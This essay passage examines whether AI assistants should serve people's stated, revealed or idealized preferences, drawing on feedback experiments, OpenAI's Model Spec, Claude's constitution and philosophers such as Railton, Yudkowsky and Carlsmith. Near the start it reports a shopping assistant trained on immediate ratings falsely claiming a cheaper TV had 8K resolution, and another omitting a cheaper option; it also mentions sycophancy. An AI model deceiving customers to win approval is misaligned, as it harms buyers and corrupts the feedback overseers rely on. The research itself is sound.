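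In one of their simulated conversations, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest one that had it. The store sold 8K sets for $1,860 and $1,438, and a $1,010 set with no resolution listed. The assistant that learned from immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The assistant that learned from hindsight feedback correctly recommended the $1,438 set. Immediate feedback can reward a false claim because the customer gives the rating before finding out whether the claim is true.

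Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to make imaginary purchases, half with each type of assistant. They gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and hid the products' features so that participants had to ask the assistant about them. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the item.

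The researchers also calculated each participant's "true utility", which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that failed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so the $1,860 television would have scored about 0.77.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
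|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the assistants were equally good. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility. The results suggest that it is better to ask people after they know the outcome, which partly idealizes their preferences. They are not an argument against asking people, because the second rating is a stated preference too.

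The feedback used to train the assistants came from a large language model acting as the customer, not from the participants or other human raters. Liang and colleagues checked this substitute on ten scenarios with 30 people each, and in all ten its choice of the better of two stores matched the majority's. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. The researchers also assigned the participants their requirements, which made success easy to measure but left out people who don't know what they want or who want something that is bad for them.

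Hindsight feedback is also limited, because buyers learn about the item they bought but not about the ones they missed. In another simulated conversation, an assistant trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks and didn't mention a $770 one that also had them. The customer got what they needed, so they had no reason to complain.

### Written instructions and past choices

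People increasingly state their preferences to AI systems by writing instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang compared such instructions with people's choices. Their 267 American participants each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries with different chances of winning different amounts of money. Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could see their earlier choices while writing it. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the AI's predictions. Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because their choices and the AI's decisions affected real bonuses.

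Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of new choices when it saw the person's earlier ones, 71% when it saw their prompt, and 65% when it had no information about them. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from the prompt, if they came from the harder questions.

Part of the problem seems to be how people write. When Claude wrote prompts based on participants' earlier choices, an agent using those prompts reached 73%, not significantly different from the 74% reached using the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. A written prompt can therefore capture most of the information in the choices, but many people didn't manage to write one that did. AI-written prompts are not always better, though. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the prompts, an agent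 using them reached only 71%.

People gained most from showing their choices instead of writing prompts when those choices violated the standard economic theory of risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $10 to an 80% chance of $14, but prefers a 20% chance of $14 to a 25% chance of $10. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so the theory predicts the same preference in each. Participants who showed no such reversals did about equally well with choices and prompts. The advantage of choices grew with the number of reversals, perhaps because the preferences of people with more reversals were harder to describe.

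Whether choices or prompts worked better also varied from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When the researchers asked participants which they would rather give the agent, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

The experiment used people's choices as its measure of accuracy. This is fairly reasonable for lotteries, where people have little reason to say one thing and want another. It would work poorly for a shopper who asks for vegetables and buys pizza, because an agent that followed the request would be marked wrong each time the shopper bought pizza. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when short-term temptation or the wish to look good makes statements differ from choices. They measured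 how well people communicate the preferences they will act on, and left open whether an AI should satisfy those preferences.

They also gave agents both the prompt and the earlier choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. So how much a statement counts depends partly on which model a person uses, unless developers decide this deliberately.

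### Instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, published in October 2026, says the company's models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. The word "signal" implies that an instruction is evidence of what people value, and "ordinarily" allows other evidence to outweigh it.

However, the Spec limits what a model may infer. Users can ask for an answer that takes a particular side, but the model should not assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it, Newsroom America reports. This rule prohibits one way of producing the sycophancy seen in April 2025, but OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

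*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally, seek immediate approval, or "privately decide" what someone really wants. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it should not act as though the user had already changed their mind just because it expects them to.

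That restriction makes an instruction more than evidence of what the user values. If it were only evidence, a model that could predict the user's values accurately enough could ignore it. Under OpenAI's guidance, the user's decision carries authority even when the model expects them to regret it. An assistant that followed this guidance might remind the shopper about Sunday's plan to eat more vegetables, but it would order the pizza if they still wanted it.

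## Idealized preferences: satisfying what people would want if better informed

Under OpenAI's guidance, a user who decides to send an angry email has the final say, even if the model predicts regret. Someone who thinks AI should satisfy idealized preferences would start from the regret. If the user had foreseen it, they would not have wanted to send the email, and on this view that is the preference that counts. The argument has five steps:

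1. Satisfying a person's preferences is good for that person.
2. Satisfying a preference that rests on a mistake is not.
3. Idealizing a person's preferences removes the mistakes.
4. So what is good for a person is satisfying their idealized preferences.
5. AI systems should do what is good for the people they serve, so they should satisfy idealized preferences.

Philosophers and economists worked out versions of the first four steps long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for rational choice. Harsanyi wanted social policy to count only true preferences, and even among these he excluded antisocial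 ones such as sadism and envy.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton changed the question slightly, asking what a person's fully informed self would want their actual self to want. His character Lonnie is ill while travelling and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's condition, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton frames the question this way because the two selves may need different things. For example, someone who knows everything has no use for a French dictionary, but might well want their ignorant self to buy one.

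### Mistakes about means and about ends

The claim that mistaken preferences don't count is most convincing when the mistake is about how to get something. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him, since he asked for it only because he guessed wrong about where the diamond was.

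But an assistant doesn't need idealized preferences to get this right. Fred actually wants the diamond, and Lonnie wants to feel better. The assistant only has to treat each request as evidence of a goal the person already has. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wonders whether idealization is appealing partly because people confuse it with this simpler kind of correction.

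Idealization has a larger effect when it would change what someone wants for its own sake, but it is then harder to say what counts as a mistake. Carlsmith's example is an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn them into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. The altruist may think of it as brainwashing, but after reading it they would say it had opened their eyes. A procedure that exposes people to all available information would include the novel, and the idea of being well informed does not determine which description is right.

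### Does information suffice?

The standard in Hendrycks's printed definition is being "suitably informed", which doesn't cure weakness of will. Someone who knows exactly what crisps will do to their arteries and eats them anyway may like crisps enough to accept the risk, so there is no error to remove. Or they may think they should eat fruit but give in to temptation, and then more facts won't help.

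The AI Safety Book website closes this gap by adding perfect judgement, but someone then has to define it. If perfect judgement means caring as much about one's health in forty years as about tonight, the designer has largely decided in advance that the person should not eat the crisps. If it only means having consistent preferences, a person can have perfect judgement and still happily eat them.

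Railton's question avoids some of this, because Lonnie-Plus is not sitting in front of the bowl and his advice reflects no craving of his own. But consulting someone removed from temptation is also a choice, and Carlsmith asks why an idealization procedure should favour what people think when calm over what they think in the grip of a desire. Someone planning next week's meals after a large lunch may be a poor judge of how much a hungry person will enjoy dinner.

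Hendrycks mentions that idealization could also include moral consideration. Perhaps malicious preferences would not survive a proper idealization. Harsanyi evidently didn't rely on that, since he excluded them by a separate rule. A designer who builds morality into the procedure may get more acceptable results, but it is then less clear that they are the person's own preferences.

### Is there one answer?

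Hendrycks points out that a person's deliberation could lead to different preferences even with the same inputs, perhaps depending on the order of their experiences. For example, someone who reads the Stoics before meeting a charming libertarian may end up with different values from someone who meets the libertarian first.

Two philosophers raised the more basic objection that nobody could be fully informed in the way the theory requires. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considered how an idealized self could learn what each possible life is like. Descriptions seem inadequate, since reading about parenthood is not much like being a parent. Living every life in turn wouldn't work either, because some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. A person who remembers Paris can't know first-hand what it is like never to have left the village. The idealized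 self might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But it would then compare the lives from a viewpoint that belongs to none of them, and it is unclear why that viewpoint should be reliable.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati added that what people notice and appreciate depends on what they are like. A solitary scholar and a nightclub owner would take different things from the same evening. Rosati argued that no single person could take up all these perspectives, and that a being who did would be so unlike the actual person that its preferences might have no authority for that person.

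These objections are much stronger against advice about how to live than against advice about dinner. Choosing between two meals doesn't require anyone to survey all possible lives, and under most reasonable procedures the shopper would probably not want food poisoning. Carlsmith, who takes seriously the worry that idealization could give many different answers, still expects few of his possible idealized selves to want to spend their lives eating bricks. A defender of idealized preferences can therefore say that an AI system should act where the procedures give the same answer and leave the rest to the person. But the theory would then offer the least guidance on the decisions where people most want help, such as whether to have a child.

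### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what justifies appealing to idealized preferences. We usually have good reason to prefer judgements made under better conditions. Someone with a working watch is a better judge of the time than someone without one, because the time doesn't depend on what either of them thinks. But if a person's good is simply whatever they would want under ideal conditions, there is no independent fact for those conditions to help them find. Enoch suspected that theorists idealize mainly to avoid the embarrassing results of counting actual preferences.

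His challenge applies to idealized preferences as a target, but not as evidence of enjoyment or of objective goods, which informed people may well be better at recognising. Preference-satisfaction theorists can't rely on that defence, so they need another. Sobel offered one in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), arguing that information matters because it lets people respond to an option as it really is. For example, someone who wants a puppy that is actually a lifelike robot feels affection for something that isn't there. This seems a good reason to correct false beliefs, but it doesn't obviously justify imagining people as calmer or more strong-willed.

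### The grass-counter and the country music fan

Even if the procedure works and gives one answer, that answer may not seem worth acting on. Hendrycks describes someone whose only preference after idealization is still to count the blades of grass on a lawn. We may think this preference has no value, however much the person enjoys satisfying it, and conclude that preferences count only if they aim at something worthwhile, which leads towards an objective goods theory. Hendrycks also gives the opposite response, that ranking other people's pursuits is elitist and we should let them decide what is valuable.

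A defender of idealized preferences should probably accept the grass-counter's preference, because idealization is supposed to remove errors and the grass-counter hasn't made one. On this view, an assistant would be right to help them count grass.

In Hendrycks's other case, a fan of country music has an idealized preference for opera but is miserable when listening to it. Opera hardly seems good for this person, and imposing it on them would also violate their autonomy.

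Railton's version of the theory handles the case quite well. The informed self may love opera and still know that the actual fan hates it, so it wants the fan to have more country music. This assumes that the informed self is sympathetic. Sobel worried that it might see the actual self's limitations as we see severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual self would be better off dead.

Another reply is to require that the actual person could find the result appealing. Railton accepted a similar requirement, that what is good for someone must appeal to them to some degree, at least if they are rational and aware of it. Hendrycks considers the suggestion that a correct procedure would never produce a preference so alien that the person wouldn't enjoy satisfying it. He doubts this because acquiring the understanding that idealization requires might itself be a transformative experience.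 A theory can simply stipulate the requirement, but the actual person's tastes then limit what idealization can reveal.

The simplest reply is that an AI system should advise people instead of imposing anything on them. The assistant could mention that the fan might grow to like Verdi, and then play whatever they ask for. Accepting this reply means giving up the last step of the argument as stated. Even if satisfying an idealized preference would be good for someone, it doesn't follow that an AI system may do it without their consent. Similarly, a doctor who knows the best treatment may not force it on a patient.

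### The AI ideal advisor

Hendrycks describes an "AI ideal advisor" along these lines. His example is someone who hates exploitation and already goes to some trouble to avoid emissions, but doesn't know that some of their groceries are unethically produced. The advisor would know the supply chains and could tell this person about the problem. It would be disinterested, favouring no brand or nationality unless told to. Emotion would not sway its advice, and it would apply the same moral principles in every situation.

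In this example the shopper already wants ethical food and lacks only facts, so the advisor corrects a mistake about means. The advisor's task is harder if the shopper's own moral views conflict, because an advisor that applies consistent principles must decide which of them to keep. It must also choose which facts to mention and in what order, and if it can predict the shopper's reactions, it could use that choice to steer the shopper. Advice respects autonomy only when the advisor doesn't manipulate people. Hendrycks finds the idea highly appealing, but says building such an advisor would require a clear way to idealize preferences as well as solutions to many of the technical safety problems in his book.

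### Coherent extrapolated volition

Hendrycks notes that AI safety researchers have discussed a similar idea called "coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

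The procedure can correct more than factual errors because it also takes into account people's wish to be better. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred really wants, because Fred would be horrified by it if he became that person.

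Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction about what someone would want.

| Measure | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the wish is | A 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | Not wanting a banana if given one, but complaining if not |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person | A future self who values cheesecake enormously, for reasons the present self can't grasp |

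The greater these are, the less the AI should do based on the prediction, especially if that means making something happen. In Yudkowsky's example, an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake may be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but it is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

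Yudkowsky set a stricter limit for people who help each other. A friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". OpenAI's guidance on the angry email follows roughly the same rule. But Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a superintelligence granting wishes. If Fred dismissed a warning and then died of his wish, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting him.

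Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation from a website that hosted articles on alignment, says the proposal is too complicated for a first attempt at advanced AI. It also describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but a helper could see what the diner picks when offered all three at once, or let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It would not be helpful to give a vegetarian pepperoni because they would like the taste best. A helper can thus be useful without a complete theory of idealization, though here it helps mostly by respecting what the diner already wants.

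### Carlsmith's critique

Carlsmith questions the view that what is valuable for a person is determined by what an idealized version of them would value. He asks what makes one idealization procedure the right one and considers three answers.

One way to choose an idealization is to say that the facts determine which one is right, for instance because full information is obviously better than partial information. But a being with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and can't explain why in terms the present Joe would understand. The present Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies. It isn't clear whether galaxy Joe has recognized something precious or has just become alien to the present Joe.

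The right procedure might instead be the one the person now favours. But people are often torn about which to favour, and they can be wrong. For example, someone might favour a procedure that locks in their current beliefs before they have learned much. The last option is the procedure the person would favour after idealization. This is circular, and Carlsmith compares it to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. It also rules out very little, since a thoroughly brainwashed person would endorse the brainwashing.

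Yudkowsky had seen part of this problem. He wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated. He accepted that programmers must supply an initial procedure, which could later rewrite itself. He hoped the programmers would not need to get it exactly right, but admitted that different starting points might lead to different final procedures.

Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are possible advisers, not authorities. A person can decide how much to trust each of them, and by deciding, partly creates the values they hoped to discover. If he is right, a person would still have something to decide even if an AI system perfectly predicted what they would want after reflection. The system could report its prediction, but it could not treat the question as settled.

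### Reflection in Claude's constitution

Carlsmith later became a lead author of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It uses an idealized preference to decide when it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude. The acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it. This is different if they have said that they want to improve their skills.

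Anthropic asks Claude to weigh users' immediate wants, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing, rather than making what they would endorse on reflection the general target. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should say so and then try to fix it their way. It should also avoid assuming too much about what users "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. So Claude may use a guess about what someone would want on reflection to avoid fostering dependence, but it has much less licence to overrule a decision about their own life on that basis.

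### Replacing preferences as the target

Some critics would not use preferences of any kind as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a person's preferences change over time, differ between contexts and are sometimes incomplete, so they can't guide a general-purpose assistant in every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, roughly as a good doctor follows the standards of medicine as well as the patient's wishes. They accept that matching preferences can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost.

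A defender can answer that the standards themselves depend on idealized preferences. A good assistant presumably tries to give people what they would want if they understood the options, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend alignment with informed preferences "where possible". An agreement on the standards would also have little authority if the people negotiating it relied on false beliefs. But if informed preferences matter only where the standard for the role makes them relevant, then the standard is the target, and the preferences are one of the things an assistant consults to meet it.

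Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to aligning AI with negotiated standards as well as with preferences. They worry that people with bad values could agree on bad standards. They cite survey data in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. They would instead train AI to be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt it to local values only where those limits allow.

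They intend their limits to hold even when idealized preferences conflict with them. They point out that exaggerating a treatment's chances of success can make patients more likely to stick to it. If people would endorse such lies on reflection, an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would tell those lies, but theirs never would. They also argue that Yudkowsky's proposal already includes half of theirs, because working out what people would want if they knew more requires accuracy and competence.

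The bribery figures count against aligning AI with people's actual attitudes, but not against aligning it with what they would want if better informed. Kazeev and Phan defend their limits partly by saying that people want accurate and honest AI "when reflecting", which is an appeal to idealized preferences. A defender could accept honesty as a fixed limit on how an AI system helps people and still hold that idealized preferences determine what it should help them do. Competence also has to serve some goal. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, but the shopper who asks for vegetables and buys pizza has two goals, and an accurate, honest and lawful assistant could fill the cart with either.
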